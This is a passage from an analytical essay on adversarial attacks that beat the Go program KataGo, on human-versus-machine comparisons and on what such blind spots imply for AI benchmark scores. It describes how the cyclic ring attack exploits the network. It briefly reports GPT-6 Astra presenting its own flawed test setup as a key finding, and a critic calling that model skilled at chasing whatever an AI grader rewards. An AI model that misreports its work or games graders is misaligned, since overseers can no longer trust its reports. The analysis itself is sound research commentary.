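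In Go, White usually receives a fractional number of points as compensation for moving second, so there are no draws. If a program always plays the same move in the same position, its exploitability is therefore exactly 0 or 1. It is 0 if the program always wins with the colour that wins under perfect play, and 1 if some sequence of moves beats it every time. A single mistake that an opponent can reach raises exploitability from 0 to 1.

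Exploitability is more informative in games with hidden cards, where good players have to vary their play. Timbers and colleagues tested a program on Leduc poker, a tiny version of poker for which they could compute the best possible opponent exactly. After training for 100,000 games, the program would have lost about 2.4 per game to its best opponent, slightly more than a player choosing at random would lose to that player's best opponent. It lost only 0.72 per game to a program close to perfect play, so the head-to-head result greatly understated its weakness.

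For Go and chess, they suggest also measuring how much training an opponent needs to beat the program. Tseng and colleagues later made this one of their standards of robustness.

### Whether circles disappear among strong players

*Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) argues that ways of playing a game beat one another in circles less often near the highest level of play. It pictures all the possible ways of playing as a spinning top, where height represents general strength and width represents how many ways of playing at that strength beat one another in circles. The shape is widest somewhere in the middle and narrows both toward perfect play at the top and toward the bottom, where players are trying to lose.

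Czarnecki and colleagues prove that Go contains a circle of at least $2^{1000}$ strategies, in which each beats the next and the last beats the first. Each player first spells out an identity number through the order in which it fills its own half of the board. It then plays on to win or resigns, according to a fixed table of who should beat whom. The table can contain any pattern of wins, including this circle. They note that players who spend half the game exchanging numbers would be weak, so the proof shows that the spinning top is wide in the middle, but not that its upper part is narrow.

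They rely on experiments to show the narrowing. For each of several games, they created about 1,000 players by varying the strength and random choices of search programs. They then looked for the mixture of players that no single player could beat on average, removed the players in it, and repeated this with the rest. If the group removed at any stage is large, many players beat one another in circles. The groups were largest at medium strength and small at the top. *JiangJun* (2023) used the same measure of group size and found the same pattern in Chinese chess.

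The Go experiment used a 3 by 3 board, so it could not have revealed the cyclic attack, which needs a board of at least 12 by 12. Wang and colleagues present their adversary as evidence against the idea that comparisons involving players as strong as KataGo should be mostly transitive. In the simplest version of the spinning top, every player in a higher layer beats every player in a lower one. Players who beat one another in a circle must then share a layer, which would put KataGo in the same layer as a novice.

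Czarnecki and colleagues could reply that KataGo is far from perfect play and belongs in the wide part of the top. Nobody can rule this out, because nobody knows how close to perfect it is on a full board. Their more realistic version also allows some weak players to beat stronger ones, as long as the stronger group does better overall. So the adversary doesn't refute the general shape, but it shows that being stronger than every human doesn't guarantee that a program is high enough for circles to disappear. Czarnecki and colleagues also warn that training can produce very weak strategies that happen to beat a strong opponent, and they mention exploits that people found in OpenAI Five, a program for the video game Dota 2.

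### Why self-play can leave a weakness in place

Game theory gives a reason to expect self-play to remove weaknesses. In an idealised form called fictitious play, each new strategy is the best reply to the average of all earlier ones. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, this average approaches a strategy that nobody can exploit. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, if the average so far contains too much rock, the best reply is paper, which makes rock less common in the average. The share of each choice gradually approaches a third. A program that replied only to its latest version would cycle from rock to paper to scissors forever.

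In fictitious play, an attack on rings would eventually be the best reply to the average strategy. It would then become part of that average, and later strategies would have to deal with it. KataGo's training differs because its search only approximates the best reply and uses the same network to judge the position for both sides. If the network wrongly rates a ring as safe, the search doesn't favor attacking it, and the network never learns to defend it. Random exploration would have to produce many coordinated moves before the mistake led to a loss.

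A commenter on the LessWrong post suggested that forgetting might also contribute. The network might learn that rings in one corner are dangerous, forget this while learning about the next corner, and continue this way around the board indefinitely. But the networks that Tseng and colleagues repaired over nine rounds kept beating the earlier adversaries, partly because their training data still included the old games.

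Training against a varied population of opponents may help. In Czarnecki and colleagues' experiments, learners with too few opponents cycled through strategies without making progress, but above a certain number they nearly always reached the best strategy available. They prove a similar result for the simple version of the spinning top, provided the population is at least as large as the layer it has to get through. Nobody knows how large that layer is for Go. *ApproxED* (2023) instead trains directly to reduce exploitability, using learned best replies, but its tests include games as small as rock-paper-scissors.

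*Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) states that self-play in Go and chess can be expected to reach superhuman level with enough computation and a large enough network. The claim is well supported if "superhuman" refers to average results, but KataGo is a counterexample if the word means having no weakness that a person could exploit.

### The dispute over the word

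The LessWrong post appeared in February 2023, after Pelrine had beaten KataGo by hand. In the original title, the author claimed that Go had been "un-solved". Commenters objected that a game is solved only when someone knows the result of perfect play, and nobody has ever known that for full-size Go. The author then changed the title to say that there are probably no superhuman Go programs.

The author calls a program "superhuman" if no person can reliably beat it, however they prepare. One commenter objected that a computer had found the winning strategy, using 7 to 14 per cent as much computation as KataGo's training. The author replied that people prepare for chess games with computers all the time, and that if someone used a computer to find a flaw in one of Magnus Carlsen's openings and then beat him, nobody would say the computer had won.

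The commenter then imagined someone who could consult a perfect simulation of Carlsen millions of times before the game, and doubted whether the win would really be that person's own. The author answered that a person can't memorise millions of games and would have to turn the results into ideas they could apply at the board, as they would with a human trainer's advice.

That is a good defence of Pelrine's wins, since he had to understand the ring attack and adapt it during play. The comparison with Carlsen is less convincing. The author doubts that Carlsen has any flaw that a generally weak player could exploit. A human champion would also start looking for an answer after the first strange loss, whereas KataGo doesn't learn between games. Wang and colleagues note that people who play a program repeatedly can adjust their strategy in this way, which they compare to an adversarial attack.

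Wang and colleagues call KataGo superhuman because its estimated rating is higher than any person's. That rating reflects average performance against ordinary opponents, so it is compatible with Pelrine's wins. Gleave later told Scientific American that the team had started saying "typically superhuman". David Wu told the magazine that strong Go programs are "superhuman on average" but not "in the worst cases". These phrases are more accurate than "superhuman" alone or the post's title because they specify the kind of strength.

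Researchers still use "superhuman" without qualification to describe match results. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (2025) applies it to Ataraxos, a program that beat the most successful human player of the board game Stratego by a large margin. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) use it for a program that came first in ten weekly rankings of an online strategy game and beat the two strongest humans 189–67 and 32–18. Those two players won 26 and 36 per cent of their games against the program.

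## Comparing machine blind spots with human ones

Even if KataGo is "superhuman on average", its losses to the cyclic attack may show that it is a worse Go player than its record suggests, or only that it makes different mistakes from people. Wang and colleagues describe the failures as "quite different from human-like mistakes". Psychologists have long had a similar problem with infants and animals, because both often fail tests for reasons that have little to do with the ability being tested.

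### Performance and competence

Competence is what someone knows or can work out, and performance is what they do when tested. A native English speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" has only made a slip, whereas someone who can't follow a sentence in Mandarin lacks the knowledge. Firestone argues in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020) that researchers should make the same distinction when a machine fails at something people find easy.

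Babies stare longer at an object that floats without support than at one that rests on a surface, so they probably expect things to fall and drop their toys just because they have poor control of their hands. Chimpanzees that grow up around English speakers don't learn to speak, perhaps because they have the wrong vocal tract. Researchers therefore raised a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, among people who taught him sign language. He learned some words and short phrases but no grammar, which made it much more likely that he lacked the ability to learn a language.

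Firestone recommends three ways to make comparisons between people and machines fair. Researchers can put human limits on the machine, put the machine's limits on people, or give each a version of the task that suits it. The second method has been tried with image-recognition networks, which confidently label certain noisy patterns "crossword puzzle". That answer seems less absurd given that the networks have to choose from a fixed list of labels. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, made people choose from such labels too, and people picked the network's answer more often than chance. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, found that this agreement was weak and fell to near chance under stricter controls. The fixed list may therefore explain only a small part of the difference between people and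 networks.

### Whether the test was fair to KataGo

The adversary could query KataGo's network at will and practise against a program that never learned from its losses, as a person would. A human player's opponent has neither advantage. The adversary's 97 per cent win rate is therefore a poor guide to how often a player with the same weakness, but who could learn between games, would lose.

These conditions explain how the researchers found the attack and why it keeps working, but not why KataGo loses the first time. Pelrine also beat Leela Zero by hand, although the adversary had never trained against it. A person might become suspicious during play, but the gift attack worked on KataGo twice in one game.

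KataGo also had plenty of time, yet it lost most of its games even with ten million visits per move. Holding people to the machine's limits does change the comparison for games in which KataGo didn't search at all. Its network then produces each move in a single pass, so a fair human comparison might be a player with one second per move, who could easily overlook a threatened ring.

Firestone's third method, adapting the task, helps excuse the machine's losses to the passing attack, because that attack fails under the scoring people use. No such change helps excuse its losses to the cyclic attack, because the adversary really does capture the ring of stones.

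Like Nim's lessons, the attempts to repair KataGo gave it a chance to learn what it seemed to lack. New rings still beat it after nine rounds of training, whereas a person could probably learn the defence from one piece of advice.

Firestone gives an example of a machine failure that remains even when the comparison with people is fair. In 2018, researchers trained nine convolutional networks to judge whether two shapes were the same or different, and all of them stayed at or near chance. On one version of the task, people needed six examples, while the best network was not significantly above chance after a million. KataGo's failure is milder, because the repaired networks learned to save many unfamiliar rings. But the failure of one kind of network is weak evidence about what others could learn. *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines* (Funke, Borowski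 and colleagues, 2021) showed that feedback connections might not be necessary for such visual tasks, although some researchers had concluded that they were.

Researchers have tested human Go players for blind spots much less than they have tested machines. In *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the philosopher Cameron Buckner warns against "anthropofabulation", which means judging a machine against an inflated idea of human ability. Pelrine thought someone with a few months' experience might have saved the ring, but he formed that opinion by studying a game whose result he knew. Novices have beaten the adversary, but its strategy was designed to exploit KataGo.

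A better test, which nobody seems to have tried, would have amateurs take over KataGo's side 50 moves before the capture, without being told about rings, while a strong player carries out the rest of the attack. If most of the amateurs saved the ring, that would directly support the claim that this problem is easy for people.

### Images that mislead both people and machines

People may have weaknesses that no one has been able to find, because nobody can play a million games against a person who forgets each one. Researchers have partly overcome this limit with images, by searching for changes that fool networks and then showing the changed images to people.

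In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) altered photographs so slightly that people could still easily tell what they showed. In one experiment, 389 participants saw two versions of the same photograph side by side. The researchers had altered one to make networks see a cat, for instance, and the other to make them see a truck. Participants had unlimited time to choose which version looked more like a cat or, in other trials, more like a truck. Their choices changed with the question, so they weren't just picking the clearer image.

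The smallest alteration changed each pixel by at most 2 levels on a scale from 0 to 255. At that level, people chose the version the networks would choose in 52 per cent of trials, compared with 50 per cent by guessing. A network not used to make the images chose it in 85.3 per cent, almost 18 times as far above chance. The human effect was small by the usual conventions (Cohen's $d$ = 0.18). Averaged over all four strengths of alteration, the human bias was 5 to 7 percentage points.

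The result shows that some of the patterns that mislead networks also affect people. But participants rarely misidentified an altered photograph when asked what it showed, whereas networks often change their answer completely. Veerabadran and colleagues suggest several reasons for this difference, including that people learn from richer surroundings and use their vision for many purposes besides naming objects. The comparison also favours people because the researchers designed the alterations to fool networks. A search that could test millions of images directly on a person might find alterations that mislead people more often.

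The image experiments are more relevant to the meaningless stones that Lan and colleagues added to Go positions than to the cyclic attack. Those stones, like the altered pixels, are small changes an outsider makes to the input, whereas KataGo has more than a hundred turns to respond to the cyclic attack. A closer human parallel to the cyclic attack would be a strong player who keeps losing to the same plan from a weak one, and the image experiments include no such case.

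### Anti-computer chess

Game programs had weaknesses of their own long before they used neural networks. Older chess programs couldn't detect dangers beyond the end of their search unless their hand-written rules covered them. They were particularly weak in closed positions, where locked pawns restrict the pieces, and in fortresses, where the side with fewer pieces can hold out forever because the opponent can't break through. According to a blog post by the developers of Leela Chess Zero (2018), these programs shuffled their pieces about in closed positions.

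Strong players learned to exploit this weakness, with mixed success. Vladimir Kramnik won two games of his 2002 match against Deep Fritz by playing slowly for long-term advantages. He lost a later game after sacrificing a piece for an attack, because the program found a complete defence. The match ended 4–4. Garry Kasparov had tried unusual openings against IBM's Deep Blue in 1997, but they worked badly and took him away from the kind of chess he played best.

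The grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura had more success in 2008, in a three-minute game against Rybka, then the top program. Copeland, who watched it live, describes the game in *Hikaru Nakamura Crushes Computer In Blitz Chess*. Nakamura let Rybka gain space until the pawns were completely locked, then gave up both rooks for less valuable pieces. Rybka was ahead in material but couldn't get through. It pushed a pawn to avoid an approaching draw under the fifty-move rule, which was a serious mistake. Nakamura broke through, promoted most of his remaining pawns to bishops instead of queens, and checkmated Rybka on move 271.

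This has much in common with the cyclic attack. Rybka's evaluation relied on the value of the pieces, which is usually a good guide, and the harm came too late for its search to detect. Copeland remembers masters finding such methods by trial and error while the program repeated its mistakes from game to game, so human players were already benefiting from an opponent that didn't change. But Nakamura was one of the world's best players of fast chess, whereas the adversary that beats KataGo loses to novices.

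Chess programs became much stronger without losing this weakness entirely. In November 2020, Komodo beat Nakamura after starting two pawns down, according to the LessWrong post *Generalisation isn't actually that important*. The same post shows a blocked position that Stockfish evaluates as winning, although people can easily tell it is drawn. The Spectator Australia describes a similar misjudgement in an April 2025 game, when Stockfish already used a neural network. Stockfish's evaluation showed an almost certain win, but Leela gave up its queen and set up a fortress that people can readily recognise. Stockfish still won the match.

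A wrong evaluation also doesn't always lead to a wrong move. Datta's *CHESS#1244* discusses a locked position composed by the physicist Roger Penrose, in which Black is far ahead in material but can't make progress. Programs rate it as winning for Black, yet when defending as White they find every move needed to draw. In the cyclic attack, the misjudgement does affect KataGo's moves, because it rates the ring as safe and so doesn't use the turn needed to save it.

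### Real patterns and artefacts

If a program and a person disagree about a position, the program may have detected something real that people can't see. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (Buckner, 2020) takes this possibility seriously for images, relying on a 2019 study in which Andrew Ilyas and colleagues trained networks only on images altered to fool other networks. The new networks still recognised ordinary photographs well. When the researchers removed the features that make networks easy to fool, the networks became harder to fool but less accurate on ordinary photographs. The features must therefore carry real information about what the photographs show.

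A pattern that people can't see may be real or may be an artefact, which Buckner defines as something that the method of processing produces. He argues that artefacts can be useful for prediction and still mislead. A lens flare in a photograph, for example, helps to locate the sun, but there is no bright disc floating in the scene. Some birds, by contrast, have an extra type of colour receptor and can see real contrasts in plumage that looks plain and dark to us.

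For altered images, there is often no fact about which answer is right, because nobody photographed the altered object. In Go, the rules settle it. The adversary captures the ring, so KataGo's rating of it as safe was wrong and did not reflect some deeper safety that people overlook. If Wu is right that the network keeps a running total of liberties, that total is much like a lens flare, because it is useful for nearly all groups but misleading on a ring.

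Buckner suggests two tests for artefacts, both of which researchers can try on Go programs. One is to change something and observe what follows. Wu did this when he broke the ring in test positions and KataGo's error disappeared. The other is to apply many different methods to the same data, since a feature that they all find is less likely to be an artefact of any one of them. This second test gives the wrong answer for rings, because several independent programs misjudged them and their agreement could look like evidence of a real pattern. Buckner points out that the test is hard to use without knowing which differences between the methods matter. In Go, the programs most likely share the error because threatened rings are rare in training.

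His argument is more helpful for odd moves like move 37, which might reflect real patterns that people had missed.

### Anthropocentric bias

Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, describe two ways of judging a machine unfairly. Their examples are language models, but the arguments also apply to game programs. One mistake is to assume that a failure always shows a lack of competence, when something unrelated to the ability may have caused it. For example, a language model may give a higher probability to "every child has studied" than to "every child have studied", yet answer badly when asked which sentence is better English. The question requires an explicit judgment about the sentences, in addition to the grammatical ability that the test is meant to measure.

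This excuse doesn't apply to KataGo's errors with rings, because judging whether a group can be captured is a central part of Go. Millière and Rathkopf also discuss cases in which a system has a sound method but another process interferes with it, which describes Leela Chess Zero's "forgotten puzzles" well. Nobody has found a correct judgement of rings inside KataGo that another process overrides.

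They also point out that a model may fail a question only because it has too little computation, and succeed when given more. This fits some of the ring positions, where KataGo found a winning move once it searched longer, but in others even a billion visits were not enough. There also has to be some limit on the computation, because a long enough search could in principle play any position perfectly, even with a very poor network. If success after unlimited search counted, almost every program would be competent at Go.

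The other mistake, which Millière and Rathkopf call mechanistic chauvinism, is to dismiss a method because people don't use it. They argue that competence depends on how general and flexible a method is. A system that adds by a general procedure is competent at addition even if no person adds that way, whereas one that only looks up memorised sums is not.

This is a good defence of KataGo's judgement in close positions, which works against all kinds of strong opponents and which people can't reproduce. It doesn't defend how KataGo judges rings. KataGo's method is far more general than a table, since it handles countless groups that never appeared in training, but it fails when a group closes into a ring. The same criticism would apply to a person who used this method.

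### AlphaGo and insight

Halina (2021), in *Insightful artificial intelligence*, compares AlphaGo with animals that solve new problems. In one experiment, a raven faced food hanging from a long string. After a few pecks at the string, it pulled up a length, stepped on it, and repeated this until it reached the food. Psychologists who explain this as insight usually credit the bird with the ability to try out actions in its head and to apply general knowledge about objects to unfamiliar situations.

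Halina argues that tree search lets AlphaGo explore moves and their consequences before playing one, including moves that its training didn't favour. But AlphaGo learned only the standard game, so it lacks people's ability to adapt quickly to variants such as Tibetan Go, which gives extra points for occupying all four corner points.

The cyclic attack supports Halina's point that a program's simulations depend on its own model of the game, since extra search helps KataGo so little with rings. However, her examples suggest that programs do badly when the rules change. KataGo fails under the rules it trained on, so a program can encounter unfamiliar situations even in a game it has played millions of times.

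Halina still considers AlphaGo creative because its moves were new, surprising and valuable. She even credits it with "transformational" creativity, the philosopher Margaret Boden's term for changing how people think about a problem. The cyclic attack doesn't count against this, because a strong move remains strong even if the program that found it plays badly elsewhere. But Go players had to work out the ideas themselves from unexplained moves, so the change in their thinking is better evidence of the value of AlphaGo's games than of how AlphaGo produced them.

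Human Go players had blind spots too. Halina connects them with functional fixedness, the tendency to see only an object's usual purpose. Go players have a proverb that the second line from the edge is "the route to defeat", yet AlphaGo sometimes crawled along it for many moves with good results. According to Hassabis, professionals before AlphaGo believed they were approaching perfect play, so their whole community shared these mistakes without knowing it. The mistakes were much less serious than KataGo's, though, since professionals seem to have gained only about a point in the opening after they began to learn from programs.

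## What the contrast implies for benchmark scores

Spectators can safely assume that a human Go champion knows when a large group is about to die, even if no such group came up in the final, because nobody becomes a champion without learning this. The same assumption fails for KataGo, which beats champions but still misjudges large ring-shaped groups. This matters for benchmarks, the standard sets of tasks researchers use to compare AI systems, because people often read a high score as they would read a champion's record.

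The argument from Go runs as follows:

1. A score directly shows only how a system did on the tasks or opponents in the test.
2. With people, testers extend the score to a wider ability, because they know from long experience which abilities go together in people.
3. KataGo is stronger on average than any person, but it lacks an ability that every strong human player has. Abilities that go together in people can therefore come apart in a program.
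4. A program's score therefore needs separate evidence before anyone extends it to the wider ability.

None of this makes the original score false. Strange answers may be correct, and a system that gives many of them may deserve its score. An examiner who marked AlphaGo down for move 37 would probably have been wrong, and one who marked down the aimless-looking moves in a 549-move tablebase win would certainly have been.

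People who argue about benchmark scores often confuse the claim that a particular answer is correct with the claim that the system will do as well on new cases. An outside check can settle whether the answer is correct, however the system reached it, but it can't settle how well the system will do on new cases.

### A proof that nobody has to understand

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, shows how much an outside check can cover. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, found the proof with Claude, the company's language model, and released it on 20 November 2026. It consists of about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. Alpöge published no version for people to read. Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in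 Lean* that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages.

The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), certified the proof as correct. Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, already contained a statement of the hypothesis, vetted by experts. Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code and obtained the same raw proof. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem it proves is exactly Mathlib's statement. Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, then accepted the proof. Two of these checkers have formal proofs that they can't accept a false proof, assuming that set theory is sound.

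Rubinstein (2026) ran a separate check in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*. All 175,187 files compiled, and Rubinstein found that the theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. An independently written checker found no errors in the 1,484,729 declarations that the theorems rely on.

These checks don't depend on how Claude found the proof, which would be just as good if Claude had guessed every line. They also don't require anyone to understand it. Rubinstein has written a 265-page draft guide with the help of three AI systems, but it still reduces the hypothesis to thirteen statements without proving them in ordinary mathematical prose. A familiar human process doesn't guarantee a correct result. According to Torres, a 940-page draft proof by a human author appeared on the same day as Alpöge's, and within hours readers using AI models had reported problems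 in it.

The certification still rests partly on human judgement. If Mathlib's statement had been subtly weaker than the real hypothesis, the proof checkers would have accepted a proof of the wrong thing. Experts therefore had to read the statement and decide that it matches what mathematicians mean by the hypothesis. This is a small version of the question about constructs, since a perfect score is useful only if the task is the one people care about.

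The proof is much weaker evidence of how Claude would do on the next famous problem. Torres cites a description that contrasts Alpöge's months of repeated, expert-guided effort with the 377 results OpenAI released in October, most of them from a single prompt. The achievement therefore belongs partly to Alpöge, and another user might not repeat it. Published successes also leave out the failures. Suppose a system solved one in every 50 problems it attempted, and its makers released only checked solutions. Every published proof would be correct, even though the system failed 98 per cent of the time. To judge its ability, we would need to know which problems it tried, who chose them and how much help it had.

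### Level on the index, far apart at work

Evidence about new cases is harder to get, as a comparison by the research group Epoch AI shows. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines the results of many benchmarks into one number for each model. In November 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra matched Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on this index (Mowshowitz 2026, *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*). But Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Fable averaged 82 per cent and Astra 65 per cent on tasks from Epoch's own work. None of the six models in the comparison met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

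*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), an account of the previous round, explains the percentages. Epoch grades tasks such as designing graphics and planning research projects with the same list of requirements it would apply to an employee. The score is the percentage of requirements the work met, and Epoch could hand over a task only if the score were 100 per cent. By that standard, Fable's 82 per cent and Astra's 65 per cent are both failures, although Fable's work would presumably need less correcting.

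In that October round, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 both scored 65 per cent. Jaeho Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that their index scores were also close, at 166 and 164. The index therefore agreed well with Epoch's work in October, but a month later that agreement did not hold for the two models' successors.

A single number can hide differences of this kind. In Lee's separate scores by subject, GPT-6 Astra reached a record 170 in mathematics but only 164 in software engineering, where Fable 5.1 had 167. Hong and colleagues add that benchmarks favour tasks that are easy to grade, and that developers sometimes train models for the benchmarks. The models did better on Epoch's clearly defined tasks than on open-ended ones. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing so little room to write that 22 per cent of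 the runs returned no answer, and it presented these failures as a key finding about the models. A grader who checked only that the report contained a finding would have given it credit.

Another test of practical work ranks the two November models in the opposite order from Epoch's tasks, so the contrast doesn't show that Epoch's tasks measure true ability and the index doesn't. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) used 206 tasks from 14 specialised partners, in fields such as chip design, law and biology. GPT-6.2 Astra came first, though it was weak at software engineering. Mowshowitz reports that it was substantially ahead of Fable 5.2, mostly because of science-heavy fields. Epoch's staff and a biology laboratory could therefore both be right to prefer different models, because "real work" is too broad to be one construct.

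A subtest's name can also suggest that it measures more than it does. One part of GDPx covers alignment, roughly whether a system does what people intend. Astra scored 37.6 per cent there and Fable 9.3 per cent, largely because Astra asked for permission before acting and protected personal data in healthcare and insurance tasks. Mowshowitz nevertheless considers Astra "pretty misaligned" and very good at pursuing whatever an AI grader will reward. The score and his assessment may both be accurate, because asking permission in an insurance task is only a small part of what people mean by alignment.

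Even a carefully made test of job skills can produce scores that are hard to interpret. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* discusses GDPval, OpenAI's collection of realistic tasks from many occupations. GPT-5.2 reached parity with industry experts on GDPval, yet the economic effects of AI remained muted. Those muted effects are weak evidence against the test, since companies may take years to reorganise around a system that works well. The results at Epoch are more direct evidence because they concern the quality of the work.

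### Exams written for people

Many benchmarks for language models take their questions from human exams. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) ask when that is legitimate. An exam can include only a tiny share of the possible questions on a subject. They argue that exams still work for people because people misunderstand things in a few predictable ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables, instead of 5, 7 and 5, will get haikus wrong in the same way every time, so one or two questions will expose the mistake.

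They put this formally. Let $X$ be all the examples and definitions relevant to a concept. An interpretation $f$ marks each of them as valid or invalid, and $f^*$ is the correct interpretation. $F_h$ is the set of interpretations that people can have. A "keystone" is a minimal set of questions $S$ for which

$$f \in F_h \ \text{ and } \ f(x) = f^*(x) \text{ for all } x \in S \quad\Rightarrow\quad f = f^*$$

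This means that a person who answers the keystone questions correctly must have the whole concept right. A language model's interpretation may lie outside $F_h$, so it could agree with $f^*$ on every question in $S$ and differ from it elsewhere. Mancoridis and colleagues call this "potemkin understanding", after the sham villages of Russian legend, and each question the model gets wrong is a potemkin. In these terms, beating a champion is a keystone for human Go players, and a threatened ring is one of KataGo's potemkins.

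They conclude that human exams are valid for models only if models misunderstand concepts as people do. This condition is stricter than necessary, because an exam works for models as long as every wrong interpretation a model might have leads to at least one wrong answer. A model that counted letters instead of syllables would misunderstand haikus in a way that no person does, but it would fail an ordinary question about them.

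To find out how often this happens, Mancoridis and colleagues asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias, and 94.2 per cent of the definitions were correct. They then tested whether models that had defined a concept correctly could also use it to classify examples, produce new ones, or edit existing ones so that they did or did not fit. GPT-4o, for instance, correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme but completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, then correctly classified that word as not rhyming.

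The published "potemkin rates" are 0.55 for judging examples and 0.40 for both producing and editing them. The 0.55 is twice the error rate, as the models got about 27.5 per cent of the judging questions wrong. The researchers doubled it so that 1 would stand for guessing, which would get half of these yes-or-no questions right. The other two figures are ordinary error rates.

In a further, automated test, a model that had correctly answered a question from a standard benchmark wrote five related questions, answered them, and later graded answers to them, including some it had deliberately made slightly wrong. In one case, Claude worked out correctly that two people were third cousins and then rejected its own answer. Overall, the models' grades were wrong about 31 per cent of the time, which was again doubled to give a rate of 0.62. Mancoridis and colleagues call 0.62 a lower bound because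 the test doesn't count cases where a model wrongly approves its own mistake. That reasoning supports treating 31 per cent as a minimum error rate, but doubling it doesn't produce another minimum error rate.

The experiments leave the central premise about people largely untested, because no group of people took the same tests. The researchers instead give examples of mistakes that they believe nobody who understood the concept would make. Teachers have reason to doubt that people who can state a rule can also apply it. The Harvard physicist Eric Mazur found in the 1990s that students who could recite Newton's third law often still believed that a heavy truck pushes harder on a light car than the car pushes on the truck. Much like the models, those students knew the definition but didn't understand the concept. A fair comparison would give people and models the same definitions and examples,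 and count how often each group could state a rule but not apply it.

Mancoridis and colleagues considered whether defining a concept might be too easy a keystone. They also required a model to classify several examples correctly, then tested it on ten more questions. The stricter requirement improved results only modestly. This weakens the objection, although answering ten questions in a row correctly is a severe test. A student with a 5 per cent chance of error on each question would get all ten right only about 60 per cent of the time. The definition of potemkin understanding is stricter still, because one wrong answer on any question is enough to qualify.

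The rates also describe models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, which are now far behind the best, so they are not estimates for the models of late 2026. The framework is still more useful than the figures because it identifies what a tester has to assume when giving a human exam to a machine.

### What reviewers ask of a benchmark

Researchers have started to apply the vocabulary of psychological testing to language models. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean et al., 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks and found recurring problems in how they define abilities, choose tasks and calculate scores, which weaken the claims people make from the results. The review separates several parts of construct validity. Face validity is whether a test looks like a reasonable test of the ability, and content validity is whether its tasks represent all the important aspects of that ability. A test's scores should also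 agree with scores on tests of similar abilities, but not with scores on tests of different ones.

A record of Go games has excellent face validity as a test of Go skill, because playing the game is the most obvious way to test it. But its content has a gap, since the games hardly ever include a large ring of stones in danger of capture. An expert could review the record, approve every game, and still not think to ask for games that include one.

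*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) turns the requirement about agreement into something measurable. If several benchmarks all measure mathematical reasoning, models that do well on one should tend to do well on the others, which is convergent validity. The scores should be less closely related to those on tests of something else, which is discriminant validity. The simplest way to express this is a latent factor model, which in its usual form is

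$$x_{ij} = \lambda_j \theta_i + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

Here $x_{ij}$ is model $i$'s score on benchmark $j$, measured from the average, and $\theta_i$ is the model's ability, which can't be observed directly. The coefficient $\lambda_j$ is how strongly scores on the benchmark depend on that ability, and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is everything specific to that benchmark, including chance.

Mancoridis and colleagues used two automated tests for potemkins, which singled out different models even though both look for a model that disagrees with itself. One test used related questions, and the other had each model produce examples of a concept and later judge whether those examples fitted. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 did worst at judging their own examples but were among the better models on the related questions. o3-mini did best at judging its own examples but worse than average on the related questions. Across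 all nine models, the published figures for the two tests have a correlation of about −0.5. With nine models that could be chance, but the figures provide no evidence that the tests measure one underlying tendency.

Adding benchmarks helps only if they differ in what they leave out, because tests that agree with each other can all miss the same weakness. Suppose a statistician compared a hundred Go programs by their results against amateurs, professionals and other ordinary programs. The three sets of results would probably agree closely, and the factor $\theta$ would be a good measure of strength in ordinary games. But none of those games would include a planned attack on a ring, so the analysis would miss the programs' weakness to it.

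### Whether a valid score requires solving problems as people do

The *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* (2014), published by three American professional associations, give some support to the view that how a test-taker solves problems matters. They list response processes as one of five sources of evidence for validity. If a test is meant to measure mathematical reasoning, for example, testers should find out whether people are reasoning or just following a routine that works on those particular questions. Someone could argue on these grounds that a program that wins by inhuman means lacks the ability its score is supposed to represent.

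One practical argument for human-like solving is that people have a good idea of where other people go wrong and can plan for it. An editor, for example, checks a tired colleague's work more carefully. KataGo's users get no similar warning, because its estimated chance of winning often stays above 99 per cent until just before it loses a ring of stones.

The opposing view is that the evidence should fit the claim. Michael Kane, a specialist in educational measurement, developed this into what he calls an argument-based approach to validity. A tester first sets out every step from the observed answers to the proposed conclusion, and then looks for evidence at each step, with the most effort going to the weakest. Applied to KataGo's match record, Kane's main steps look like this:

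| Step | What the tester infers | KataGo |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring | The recorded results are right | Secure, apart from the dispute over dead stones in the passing attack |
| Generalisation | More games of the same kind would go the same way | Very well supported |
| Extrapolation | The program would also do well outside those games | Fails against planned attacks on rings |
| Decision | The score justifies a particular use | Good for studying openings, but risky on a server where opponents know the attack |

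None of these steps requires a program to think like a person. The scoring step is enough for someone who wants only a correct proof, but someone who wants a Go tutor for ordinary positions also needs generalisation. How the program works becomes important when a claim goes far beyond what anyone can test, because understanding its method may then be the only way to tell where it will fail.

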